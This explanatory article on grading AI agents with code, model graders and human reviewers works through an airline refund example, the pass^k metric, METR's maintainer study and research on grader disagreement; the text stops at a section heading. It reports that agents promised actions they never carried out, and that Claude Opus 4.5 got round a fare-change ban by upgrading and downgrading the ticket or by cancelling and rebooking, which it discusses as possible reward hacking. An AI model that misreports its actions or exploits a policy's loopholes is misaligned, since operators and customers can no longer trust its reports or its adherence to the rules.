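# Combining automated and human evaluation of AI agents

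## How an agent evaluation works, and why it needs both tests and people

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it use tools to act over many steps. Unlike a simple chatbot, which answers questions, an agent can look up a record, change it, read the result and decide what to do next. To evaluate an agent, developers give it tasks, record what it does and score the results. Programs, other AI models and people each do part of the scoring. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026), organisations use these scores to decide, among other things, whether to deploy an agent, roll it back or grant it autonomy.

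### A customer-service agent and its parts

An airline might use an agent to help customers who want to change a booking or get a refund, under a written policy. This example is based on the airline half of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a public set of test tasks built at the company Sierra. The simulated airline has a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and tools that read or change it. Before any change, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer. Anyone may cancel within 24 hours of booking. After that, an economy passenger may cancel only if the airline has cancelled the flight or travel insurance covers the reason. Refunds go to the original payment method in five to seven business days. The booking software does not enforce the cancellation rules, so an agent that misreads the policy can pay out money the airline does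 not owe.

The model inside the agent only produces text. The *scaffold* is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions and carries out the tool calls the model writes. An evaluation therefore scores the model and scaffold together, and the same model may score differently in a different scaffold.

A *task* is one test item, with a starting situation, an instruction and criteria for success. In τ-bench, the instruction goes to a second AI model that plays the customer, so the agent can find out what the customer wants only by asking. A *run* is one attempt at a task. The *transcript* is the full record of a run, including messages, tool calls and results.

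The *outcome* is the state of the database when the run ends, which may differ from what the agent says it did. In an example from Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found that agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action after the customer had agreed to it, then never made the tool call.

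### Three kinds of grader

A *grader* is whatever scores a run or some part of it. Anthropic's guide sorts graders into code, model and human.

A code grader is a program with fixed checks. In τ-bench, it compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced, and it searches the agent's messages for facts the customer needed, such as an amount. These checks cost almost nothing per run and always give the same result on the same evidence, but they miss anything the programmer did not write a check for. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can get full marks on their benchmark for a return that the customer never confirmed. The code can also be wrong. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) traced a reported success rate of 94.3% to a scoring fault and got 65.5% after correcting it.

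A model grader is an AI model that reads the transcript and scores it against instructions or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria with rules for scoring each. It costs more than code and much less than a person. It can assess things that a database comparison can't, such as whether the agent described the refund rules correctly. It may score the same run differently each time, and it has the underlying model's biases. Anthropic recommends checking its scores closely against those of human experts before relying on it.

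Human graders are the reference for checking the other two kinds, but they are slow. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three data-science professionals, each with over ten years' experience, reviewed τ-bench retail transcripts. They took about 20 minutes per transcript, even though they only checked errors a model had already flagged. At that pace, 50 tasks with four runs each would take about 67 hours. People also tire, and two reviewers may read the same conversation differently.

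Anthropic advises using code where possible, models where code won't do, and people sparingly, to validate the rest. This advice comes from the company's own account of what worked for it and its customers, not from a controlled comparison of different mixes, but the division of labour makes sense once all three graders score the same run.

### One refund run, three verdicts

The guide includes a sample grading plan for a refund. Code checks that the ticket is resolved, the refund was processed and the conversation took no more than ten turns. It also checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund within $100 and sent a confirmation. A model grader checks that the agent showed empathy, gave a clear explanation and based its replies on the policy. The sample has no human grader, so suppose the airline writes a similar plan and adds one.

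An invented customer bought a $240 economy ticket with travel insurance nine days ago and has since fallen ill. She first writes that she is ill and wants to cancel and get a refund. The agent finds her profile, reads the reservation, sees the insurance and cancels the ticket. It then tells her that the $240 will be on her card tomorrow.

| Criterion | Code grader | Model grader | Human grader |
|---|---|---|---|
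| One cancellation, $240 to the original card, no other change in the database | Pass | Not assigned | Not assigned |
| Agent looked up the customer before cancelling | Pass | Not assigned | Not assigned |
| Agent's statements match the policy | Not assigned | Fail | Fail |
| Customer said yes after seeing the details | Not assigned | Pass | Fail |

Judged on the outcome alone, this run is perfect. The model grader catches the false promise about tomorrow but accepts the customer's opening message as consent. The human grader, who works on the airline's refunds desk, doesn't accept it, because the policy requires a yes to a listed action and this customer never saw a list. The person would still be a poor replacement for the code. If the agent had sent the money to the wrong one of two cards on file, the conversation would have read the same, and a person would have noticed only by comparing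 payment numbers.

Runs like this one are common. Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench and had a model grader check every run against the policy and the customer's requests. The grader found at least one violation in 27% to 78% of the runs that passed the benchmark's own check, depending on the model and on whether the setting was the airline or the shop. The researchers then read all 131 flagged airline runs and confirmed about 94% of them, which is good evidence that the flags were mostly right. Nobody reports reading the unflagged runs in the same way, so we know little about the violations the grader missed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found markedly lower violation rates among the most recent.

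Some violations also matter more than others. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes an airline run in which a customer with seven reservations asked the agent to find and cancel the ones that clashed. The agent cancelled the right two, the database recorded the refunds, and the run received full marks. The paper's tool, which extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has model graders check them, found several breaches. The agent had told the customer that her itinerary now made more sense, although the policy bans subjective comments. It had also not rechecked the reservations to confirm the cancellations. No airline would withdraw an agent over the comment, but the missing check could matter a great deal, because a tool call can fail without an error message. Before any grading, somebody has to decide which broken rules turn a pass into a fail.

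### Why agents are harder to grade than single answers

A grader can often compare a single answer with a reference answer, but an agent may reach the same correct refund by several routes, for example by using different tools to look up the customer or reading reservations in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents repeating a task tend to choose similar kinds of action but vary the order. Because routes can vary, Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls and prefers to grade what the agent produced. That advice doesn't fully cover customer service, where asking before cancelling is part of the job.

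Even one company's documents can differ on whether an agent's unexpected solution is acceptable. The τ-bench policy forbids changes to the flights on a basic economy ticket, but it lets passengers upgrade their cabin, and tickets in higher cabins allow changes. Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded customers and then moved their flights. The benchmark counted only a refusal as correct, so these runs were marked as failures. Anthropic's guide mentions such a case and calls the result a better solution for the user. Anthropic's system card for the model, the technical document that accompanied its release, describes the behaviour as conflicting with the apparent intent of the policy. Both readings are defensible. Comparing databases cannot show which is right, and a model grader's verdict would only be a guess at what the airline wanted, so the airline has to clarify its policy.

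Errors also build up over a run. If the agent quotes a wrong price early on, the customer may choose a different option, and the agent can then carry out every later step correctly for a request the customer would not otherwise have made. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, compared repeated runs of coding agents and found that they often diverged within the first few percent of the text, after which small differences grew into different strategies. A grader that checks only the final result can detect that a run failed without locating the mistake.

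An agent's mistakes can also have side effects. A wrong refund has already moved money, so it can't be ignored the way a reader can ignore a wrong answer. In customer service, Rabanser and colleagues found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models they tested. They also exclude safety scores from the overall average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1% would look fine in a mean. The airline's code grader therefore has to check that the agent made the right change and that nothing else changed.

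Finally, the same agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in the next. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, started every run from an identical state and still recorded scores from 0.000 to 0.679 over three runs. On an expense-reimbursement task, one model's score went from 0.80 to 0.10. Averaging over many tasks reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on 500 coding tasks, repeating the whole set ten times for each configuration, and the overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the repetition. Scores still varied with the temperature set to zero, which should in theory remove the randomness from the model's choice of words. A two-point improvement after one pass through the tests is therefore weak evidence that an airline's agent has become better.

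### Counting successes over repeated runs

Two measures describe how an agent does over several runs of the same task. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. *Pass^k*, which Yao and colleagues introduced for work such as customer service, is the chance that all k succeed. When k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

Suppose the refund agent succeeds 75% of the time and its runs are independent. Over three runs:

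- pass^3 = 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.42
- pass@3 = 1 − (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25) ≈ 0.98

Pass@3 is a suitable measure for a programmer who can generate three solutions, test them and keep the one that works, but the airline cannot do that. If three customers arrive with the same request, the chance that the agent serves all three correctly is 42%, and with ten customers it falls below 6%. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to a person who checks its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone.

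The 42% figure holds only if every task is equally hard. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and pass^3 is calculated for each task and then averaged. If the agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds half the time on the others, its average success rate is still 75%, but pass^3 is (1 + 0.125) / 2, or about 56%. Uneven difficulty always raises pass^3, so 42% is the lowest it can be at that average success rate. GPT-5's shop results in Cao and colleagues show the size of the effect. The success rate was 0.79, which would give a pass^4 of 0.39 if all tasks were equally hard, but the measured pass^4 was 0.58.

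To estimate these figures, an evaluator runs each task n times, with n at least k, and counts the successes, c. The task's contribution to pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. A task with three successes in four runs contributes 1/4 to pass^3, because only one of the four possible groups of three runs has no failures.

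These calculations all depend on someone's judgment of whether each run succeeded. When Cao and colleagues counted a run as a success only if it also followed procedure and met the customer's requests, GPT-5's pass^4 in the shop fell from 0.58 to 0.24 on the same runs.

### The order of work

So the airline must first set the standard by deciding whether an opening request counts as consent. It can then assign each judgement to code, a model or a person, and have people grade some of the same runs as the model grader to see how closely its verdicts match theirs. Since people cannot read every run, the airline needs a rule for choosing which ones they read. It also has to audit the tests and graders, and look for runs that scored well by exploiting the test. Records of all this let an outsider check the result. Finally, someone with the authority to block the agent from handling customers'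 money must decide whether to approve it.

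## Deciding what counts as success, and who decides

The airline's policy requires an explicit yes to a listed action, but the customer in the refund run only made a request. Whoever decides whether her request counts as a yes is writing part of a *success criterion*, the rule that turns a run into a pass, a fail or a score. Such a rule involves several choices, some of which can change which agent looks better.

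### What a criterion has to settle

An evaluator can judge the outcome alone or the agent's conduct as well. Cao and colleagues scored the same runs both ways. In the shop half of τ-bench, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on outcomes, 68% to 61%. When a pass also required proper conduct, Kimi led, 27% to 16%. A single breach in any of six areas failed the run, whether the agent had broken the policy or left a customer's question unanswered. The researchers acknowledge that this treats a trivial breach like a serious one, and they suggest weighting breaches by operational risk. As a cruder alternative, the airline could list the breaches that fail a run, such as moving money without consent, and only tally the rest.

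Criteria also differ in whether they set a minimum the airline will accept or measure how good the service was. Anthropic's guide gives the example of Descript, which grades its video-editing agent on whether it avoided breaking things, did what the user asked and did it well. The first two are minimum requirements and the third measures quality. If the airline combines both kinds in one score, a warm tone can make up for a wrong refund. Separate scores avoid this, and they fit the advice in hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a practitioners' guide, that each evaluation should check one behaviour.

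Partial credit raises a similar problem. Anthropic recommends it for tasks with several parts, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. But suppose the airline gives 20 points for finding the right reservation, 20 for getting consent, 40 for the correct refund and 20 for an accurate explanation, with a pass mark of 70. An agent that does everything except the refund scores 60 and fails, while one that cancels the ticket without asking but does everything else right scores 80 and passes, although it broke the policy. Partial credit helps developers see where an agent gets stuck, but for a release decision I expect most airlines would want every essential condition met, with points only for performance beyond that.

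The airline must also decide whether one good run is enough. Pass^k counts a task as a success only if the agent succeeds on all k runs. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately. For a task with success rate p, their score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when every run ends the same way and 0 when half succeed. They then average the scores over all tasks. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on every task scores 0.25. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 50% of the time on the rest has the same average success rate but scores 0.5. An agent that always fails scores 1, so the airline can't use consistency as a criterion without also measuring the success rate.

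### Two experts, one verdict

According to Anthropic's guide, a task is clear enough if two experts in the field would independently reach the same pass or fail verdict. They should also be able to pass the task themselves. The airline can apply this test to its refund run, where consent was doubtful and the money was promised for the next day.

| Draft criterion | How two people on the refunds desk could disagree |
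|---|---|
| The agent handles the refund properly. | One passes the run because the right money went to the right card. The other fails it because of the promise about tomorrow. |
| The agent refunds an eligible customer after getting consent, and explains the refund accurately. | Both now object to the promise. They still disagree about whether the opening message was consent, and about an agent that never checked the insurance but happened to be right. |

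A third draft replaces the words that caused the trouble with things a grader can look for. The run passes only if all of these hold:

- Before cancelling, the agent read the reservation and found a ground for cancellation that the policy allows.
- Before cancelling, the agent told the customer which booking it would cancel, how much she would get back and on which card, and she agreed in a later message. A request made before that message does not count.
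- The database shows one cancellation, one refund of the full amount to the original payment method, and no other change.
- Anything the agent said about the amount, the card or the timing matches the policy. The only correct timing is five to seven business days.

Graders score tone separately, and it can't change the verdict. Both graders should now fail the run on the second and fourth points, even if they sympathize with the customer. New cases will still turn up. If the customer answers the list with "how long will that take?", for example, she hasn't agreed, and the airline can add her reply to the criterion as an example.

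Anthropic advises that everything a grader checks should be clear from the task description, so the rule about earlier requests belongs in the policy the agent receives as well as in the grader's instructions. The guide also recommends writing a reference solution, a known good run that passes every grader, to prove that the task is possible, and testing cases where the behaviour should not occur. A set of tasks in which every customer deserves a refund would reward an agent that refunds everybody.

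Experts can agree on a criterion that is wrong, for example when two colleagues share a habit that contradicts the written policy. For some kinds of work, such as software, experts disagree about the finished product even when they know the rules well.

### METR's comparison of tests with maintainers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks taken from real issues in open-source projects. An agent passes a task if its change makes the project's failing tests succeed without breaking others. In March 2026, Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how many passing changes a real project would accept. They recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project's code. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. Together they reviewed 296 AI-written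 changes covering 95 of the benchmark's tasks.

The agents ran on five models from 2024 and 2025, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each agent had one attempt and could not revise its work in response to comments, which human contributors can normally do. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code, and it thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the faults.

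The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. They knew that some changes came from people but not which ones. METR admits that this blinding was imperfect, because a maintainer could recognise a change that was already in the project, and AI-written code has a recognisable style. The maintainers worked in GitHub, as usual, but without the automatic checks that normally run alongside a review. Instead, METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests in the changes themselves, which favoured the agents.

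The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. They therefore disagreed with their own project's earlier decision on about a third of them, which is a high failure rate for the two-expert test. Much of the disagreement seems to concern finishing touches. On average, the maintainers rated the human-written changes as 90% of the way to acceptable, and they rated about 85% of the changes as at least 80% of the way there.

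METR adjusted the agents' maintainer scores by dividing them by the 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's changes, for example, its adjusted score is 50%. Before the adjustment, the agents' average score was 34.9 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Afterward, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. These two gaps imply that agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

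The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI code as often as good human code and never accept bad code. METR's standard error also leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which is based on only 47 changes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 16 and 30 points, still well above zero.

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes did not fix the reported problem or had bugs, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests without fixing the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker. These reasons matter more than the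 total number of rejections when choosing a criterion for success. A change that passes the tests but leaves the bug in place is a failure by any sensible standard, but a clumsy change that works fails only if the standard includes maintainability, and someone who needs the bug fixed today might accept it.

METR also tried a more lenient criterion, under which a change passed if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to acceptable. The adjusted scores were still only about half the test scores, so maintainers' fussiness doesn't explain the whole gap.

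The calculation also assumes that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. METR checked this on 31 failed changes covering 27 tasks and found one task where the tests had rejected valid work. Correcting for that rate barely altered the results, but METR had not chosen the 31 changes at random, so the check is only somewhat reassuring.

METR also notes that the study covers only part of one benchmark and one scaffold, that the issues were old, and that standards for open-source code may shift as agents write and review more of it. The gap also varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, and since pytest had one reviewer, it is unclear whether the project or the reviewer was stricter. METR found weak evidence that agents were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, but this mostly disappeared when it kept only the models that were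 the best at their release. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports Becker's own view that even large gaps close fast because capabilities double every three to six months. I would not apply the 24-point gap to current agents, which are much stronger.

METR's *Research Update*, a smaller study from August 2025, had similar results. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and judged none of them ready to merge. They estimated that the four passing changes would need 26 minutes of repair on average. This study had no outside reviewers and no human-written changes for comparison, but the later study added both.

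The airline could copy the design with little effort. It could mix runs that passed the database check with refunds its own staff handled, remove the names, and ask the refunds desk which ones it would approve. The approval rate for the staff's refunds would show how much of the disagreement comes from the desk.

### Runs that satisfy the customer and fail the test

A test may be stricter than the people it is meant to represent. In an airline task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded a customer out of basic economy and then changed the flight. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* notes that in other contexts, a clever way around a constraint could count as reward hacking, or gaming a rule. The airline needs a separate rule for scoring runs that cheat the test. Here, the policy permits each action the agent took, so whether the run counts as a success depends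 on why the airline bans changes to basic economy flights.

Suppose the airline bans changes to its cheapest tickets so that people who want flexibility pay more. A customer who pays for an upgrade is then doing what the airline hoped. But according to Anthropic's system card, the model also found that it could move the customer back down to basic economy afterwards, which would defeat the purpose of the ban. In another version, it cancelled the ticket and booked a new one, reasoning that this was not a modification. All of these runs would fail if graded only on whether the agent refused, and pass if graded only on whether the customer got the new flight.

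The benchmark has other unclear rules. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026), a follow-up to *Beyond Task Completion* with the same lead author, checked whether each clause of the airline policy covered the situation, dealt with edge cases, combined clearly with other clauses and relied on anything unstated. It found that seven of the 50 airline tasks had more than one defensible answer. GPT-5 succeeded in 32% of its runs on those seven and 64.5% on the rest, while the two weaker models did only about five points worse on the seven. The samples are small, and some of the failures on the seven tasks were tool errors, but if the tasks were simply harder, it would be odd for the weaker models to lose so much less than GPT-5.

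In one of the seven, an agent can do everything on the answer key and still fail. A customer complains about a delay, and the policy lets the agent offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". GPT-5 took this to mean that it had to change or cancel the reservation before offering a certificate. In one run it changed the flights and then issued a certificate for $150, the expected amount. It scored zero because the flights were unchanged in the answer key.

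The same audit found 15 unclear points in the airline's policy and only two in the shop's. Neither of the two caused a failure, because the shop's software blocks a second change to an order however the agent interprets the policy. If the airline can build a rule into its booking system, it has less need to resolve every ambiguity in its policy.

Researchers have handled such conflicts differently. Under the written rule in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), a failed airline run is the test's fault if the agent complied with the policy, reasonably met the customer's needs and failed mainly because of how the task was specified. Minor deviations count as compliance where the policy is ambiguous. When a task's answer key contradicts the policy, *PolicyBank* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, treating the key as what the organisation really requires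 and the written policy as flawed.

Both approaches are reasonable for research, but an airline that adopted either would be letting a default determine who gets money. It would do better to add a third verdict, "policy unclear", and keep those runs out of the score until someone responsible for the policy has ruled.

The ruling should change the policy itself. In τ³-bench, Sierra's next version, the maintainers instead rewrote the customers' instructions. One customer now asks for the upgrade and then the flight change, and the agent is correct to make both. Another refuses any upgrade, so the agent must decline the flight change. The policy text is the same as before, so the same question will arise with the next customer who neither asks for an upgrade nor refuses one. Cao proposes adding a sentence that bars the agent from suggesting an upgrade as a way around the ban but lets it carry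 one out if the customer asks. Anthropic reports that a stricter wording, which said the policy was intended to prevent any path to a modification, stopped the behaviour altogether.

These two repairs give the airline different policies. Under Cao's sentence, passengers who already know the trick can use it and everyone else is refused, while the stricter wording prevents anyone from using it. The airline cannot learn which policy is better from a study of agents.

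### Who can set the standard

| Who | What they know | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Product owner | What the agent is for and what mistakes cost the airline | A launch on time and a good score |
| Domain expert, such as a refunds clerk | How the rules work in awkward cases | Familiar practice, and perhaps a job |
| Customer | What they needed and whether they understood the answer | The refund, whether or not the policy allows it |
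| Other people affected, such as staff who repair mistakes | Costs that never appear in the conversation | Fewer costs passed on to them |
| Outside evaluator | How other tests have gone wrong | A reputation for rigour, and perhaps the next contract |
| Regulator | The law, and complaints across many airlines | Compliance with a minimum, with less concern for quality |

Anthropic's guide says that the people closest to the product's requirements and users are best placed to define success, and it encourages product managers, customer-success managers and salespeople to write test tasks. These people know things that engineers don't, but a salesperson whose bonus depends on the launch should not also choose the pass mark. hamel.dev describes evaluations as feedback on "user needs or business goals", and these can conflict. For example, refusing a refund may serve the business at the user's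 expense.

Customer satisfaction is a poor standard by itself. In two of the τ²-bench runs that Cao examined, Mistral offered compensation to a customer who had falsely claimed Gold status. That customer would presumably have left a good review. Customers are still the best source on whether an explanation made sense to them, and the airline can ask them that without asking them to judge the policy.

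Even careful experts have interests too. METR's maintainers have to maintain accepted code for years, so they have good reason to reject code that works but is hard to read. The test writers only wanted to know whether the code worked. Neither group was wrong, and the gap between their verdicts is the best measurement here of how much it matters who writes the standard.

For the refund agent, I think the work divides fairly naturally. The law sets minimum requirements that nobody at the airline can waive. The product owner decides what the policy is meant to achieve, since the airline bears the cost, and should put that in writing. Refund clerks turn it into conditions and supply the difficult cases. Complaints from customers, and from the staff who correct the agent's mistakes, show what the conditions missed. An outside evaluator can then look for flaws in the conditions, preferably before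 anyone has seen a score. The person who writes the criterion need not be the one with authority to approve or override a result.

### Fixing the criterion before the results

Anthropic's guide warns that teams that put off writing evaluations end up guessing the intended success criteria from a live system. Two engineers can read the same specification and interpret edge cases differently, and writing the test shows them where they disagree.

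Another reason to write the definition of success early is that people may reinterpret it after seeing the results. Suppose the airline requires a 95% success rate, the agent gets 91%, and most of the failures are about consent. A manager might sincerely argue that an opening request was always meant to count as consent, and that might even be the better rule. But if the manager already knows that this rule would turn a failure into a pass, nobody else can tell whether the result prompted the argument. The airline should therefore write down the conditions, the pass mark, the tasks and the number of runs per task before the first graded run.

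Criteria will still need to change, because real conversations turn up cases nobody thought of. When the airline changes a criterion, it should record the old and new wording, the date, who made the decision, and a reason that would make sense to someone who had not seen the scores. It should then regrade every agent's runs under the new rule and report both sets of results. Regrading only the agent that prompted the change would give it an advantage.

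The system card for Opus 4.5 shows why both scores are useful. Anthropic corrected several faults in the τ²-bench airline tasks, including the loopholes, and reported results before and after:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

The two newer models were level on the original tasks but ten points apart on the corrected ones. Anthropic was revising a test of its own product, and the revision helped its newest model most, which is a reason for caution even if every correction was sound. But it published both sets of scores, sent its fixes to the benchmark's creators and advised against using the airline section to compare models.

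Others have changed the same tasks in other ways. A Princeton leaderboard's page *Benchmark* describes a "clean" version that keeps 26 of the original 50 tasks and drops the others for reasons such as wrong answer keys and requests about dates already in the past. Sierra's own revision altered 29 of the 50. The summary of its announcement says 27, but the detailed list has 29, and Cao confirmed 29 by comparing two fixed versions of the task files. A reader who sees a score for "the airline tasks" therefore needs to know which version the agent took.

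## Assigning each judgement to code, a model or a person

Once the airline has written its criterion, it has to decide whether code, a model or a person will apply each part. A grader that lacks the evidence for a judgement can give the same wrong verdict every time.

### Splitting the standard

The airline starts by splitting its standard into separate questions, each with one answer that can be determined from a record. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) explains that when a model grader is asked a compound question, such as whether a whole run is correct, it often judges by the most prominent factor. For coding agents, the paper replaced that question with three narrower ones about the requirements, the output format and signs of errors. Each question alone gave 75.2% to 76.4% accuracy, and the three together gave 78.3%, a modest gain. Anthropic recommends using a separate model grader for each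 dimension and allowing it to answer "Unknown" when the evidence is missing.

The questions should also overlap as little as possible. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) warns that when criteria depend on each other, an agent loses points several times for one early error. For example, an agent that opens the wrong reservation could fail on eligibility, amount and explanation.

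For each judgement, the airline can then ask:

1. Can a program settle it from the database or the log of tool calls? If so, code should do it.
2. If somebody has to read the conversation, are the rules for judging it written down? If they are, a model grader can apply them. If only a refunds clerk knows them, the clerk has to judge, or write them down first.
3. What does a wrong verdict cost? An expensive mistake justifies a second grader, or a person for doubtful cases.
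4. How many runs need the judgement? At the 20 minutes per transcript that Pisupati and colleagues recorded, 1,000 runs would take a person 333 hours.

For the refund agent, "policy followed" is too broad to assign to one grader, so the table splits it in two.

| Judgement | What settles it | Cost of a wrong verdict | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount paid | Refund records before and after the run | Money lost, or owed to a customer | Code |
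| Identity checked | Order of the tool calls, and whose booking it was | A stranger could cancel someone's trip | Code |
| Policy followed: grounds for a refund | Booking time, flight status, insurance and the customer's reason | An invalid refund, or a valid one refused | Code for the records, a model for the reason, a clerk for unclear cases |
| Policy followed: consent | Messages before the cancellation | A customer loses a booking she wanted | A model, with a clerk for doubtful cases |
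| Tone | The whole conversation | A misleading quality score | A model, with a person reading a few |

Code should be the first choice wherever it can inspect the result directly. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a program and a model grader with human verdicts on 120 runs by agents that operate desktop software. Using the same checklist, the program matched the human verdict on 113 runs and the model did so on 95. The program could read the application's state, while the model worked from screenshots and had to infer the rest.

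A code grader needs the whole log, not just the tool call that moves the money. *PolicyGuard* (2026) lists 43 requirements in the τ²-bench airline policy and finds that 29 depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. A program can still check that a lookup came before a cancellation, but it can't easily determine whether a customer who said "fine, I suppose" was consenting.

Splitting a standard can also create gaps. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that satisfy every individual check but still break the overall policy. Suppose the airline requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above $100. An agent could pay $240 as three refunds of $80, and a check on each payment would pass all three, so at least one check has to cover the total.

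### Four ways of scoring the same 2,160 runs

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, measured what different graders miss on τ²-bench. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini attempted 90 airline and shop tasks, three times under each of four safeguard settings, which makes 2,160 runs. Im then scored every run in four ways:

- The benchmark's own code compared the final database and the agent's actions with the answer key.
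- A model grader, GPT-4.1 mini, read the conversation and tool calls without the answer key or the policy.
- The same model grader read them again with the policy in its instructions.
- A simple rule compared two facts: whether the answer key called for any change to the database, and whether the agent made one.

The model grader without the policy graded each run twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it matched the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of runs. The benchmark passed 53.4% of the runs, so a grader that passed every run would have matched it almost as often. The model grader came close to doing that, passing 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed.

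A benchmark can be wrong too, so Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the runs. Without seeing the answer key, the graders' verdicts or the name of the agent's model, they decided whether the agent had handled each request correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. They disagreed on at least one of these questions in 62 runs, then settled the disagreements in a meeting and recorded their reasons. The percentages below are weighted to represent all 2,160 runs.

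| Scoring method | Matched people on the request | Matched people on policy | Matched people on the decision to change the database | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's code | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% | 0 |
| Model grader | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% | 11 |
| Model grader with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% | 11 |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% | 0 |
| Passing every run | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% | 11 |

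When judging the request, the model grader wrongly passed about 40% of all runs and wrongly failed about 2%. The benchmark's code made fewer mistakes overall, but it wrongly failed about 11% of runs, so the runs it fails are also worth rechecking.

In the 11 runs in the last column, the agent made a database change that it should not have made. In one of these runs, a customer asked to cancel an airline reservation that the policy did not allow her to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. The model grader's instructions included the customer's reason for calling but not the airline's rules. She got what she wanted, which probably explains why the run looked like a success to the grader.

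Missing information only partly explains this, because the grader also passed all 11 when it had the policy. Im had shortened long transcripts to fit a limit, so he repeated the test with the full text. The grader still passed 10 without the policy and all 11 with it. To catch a forbidden cancellation, a grader has to find the relevant clause, check it against the fare, the date and the insurance, and conclude that the agent should have refused. GPT-4.1 mini apparently couldn't do this reliably. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed six of the 11 without the policy and none with it. But with the policy, it also failed 40 of the 55 runs that people had judged correct in every respect.

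The simple rule's task was much easier because the answer key already specified whether a change was due. The rule also doesn't distinguish a right change from a wrong one. For example, it would pass a run in which the agent refunded $24 to a customer who was owed $240. People found 53 runs with a wrong decision about the database, and the rule caught 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, a change was due but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

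For the airline, the rule still takes little work to add, because whoever writes a test task can record whether a refund is due. Live conversations have no answer key, so the airline would need code to work out eligibility from the booking records and a model to judge whether the customer's reason counts.

These error rates don't necessarily apply to model graders in general, because the agents and the main grader ran on models from early 2025, every model came from OpenAI, and the graders had no criteria written for the task. Model graders can do much better on narrower questions. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a GPT-5.4 grader judged 60 small parts of healthcare administration tasks and agreed with human reviewers 93.3% of the time, as often as the reviewers agreed with each other. The tasks also differed, so the narrower questions may not explain the better result.

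None of the four methods did better at judging whether the agent followed policy than passing every run. Im and his colleague also struggled, agreeing on 65% of runs at first and 74% after they narrowed the question to whether the final state complied. This is a good reason to break "policy followed" into parts before giving it to any grader.

### Who goes first, and who sees the rest

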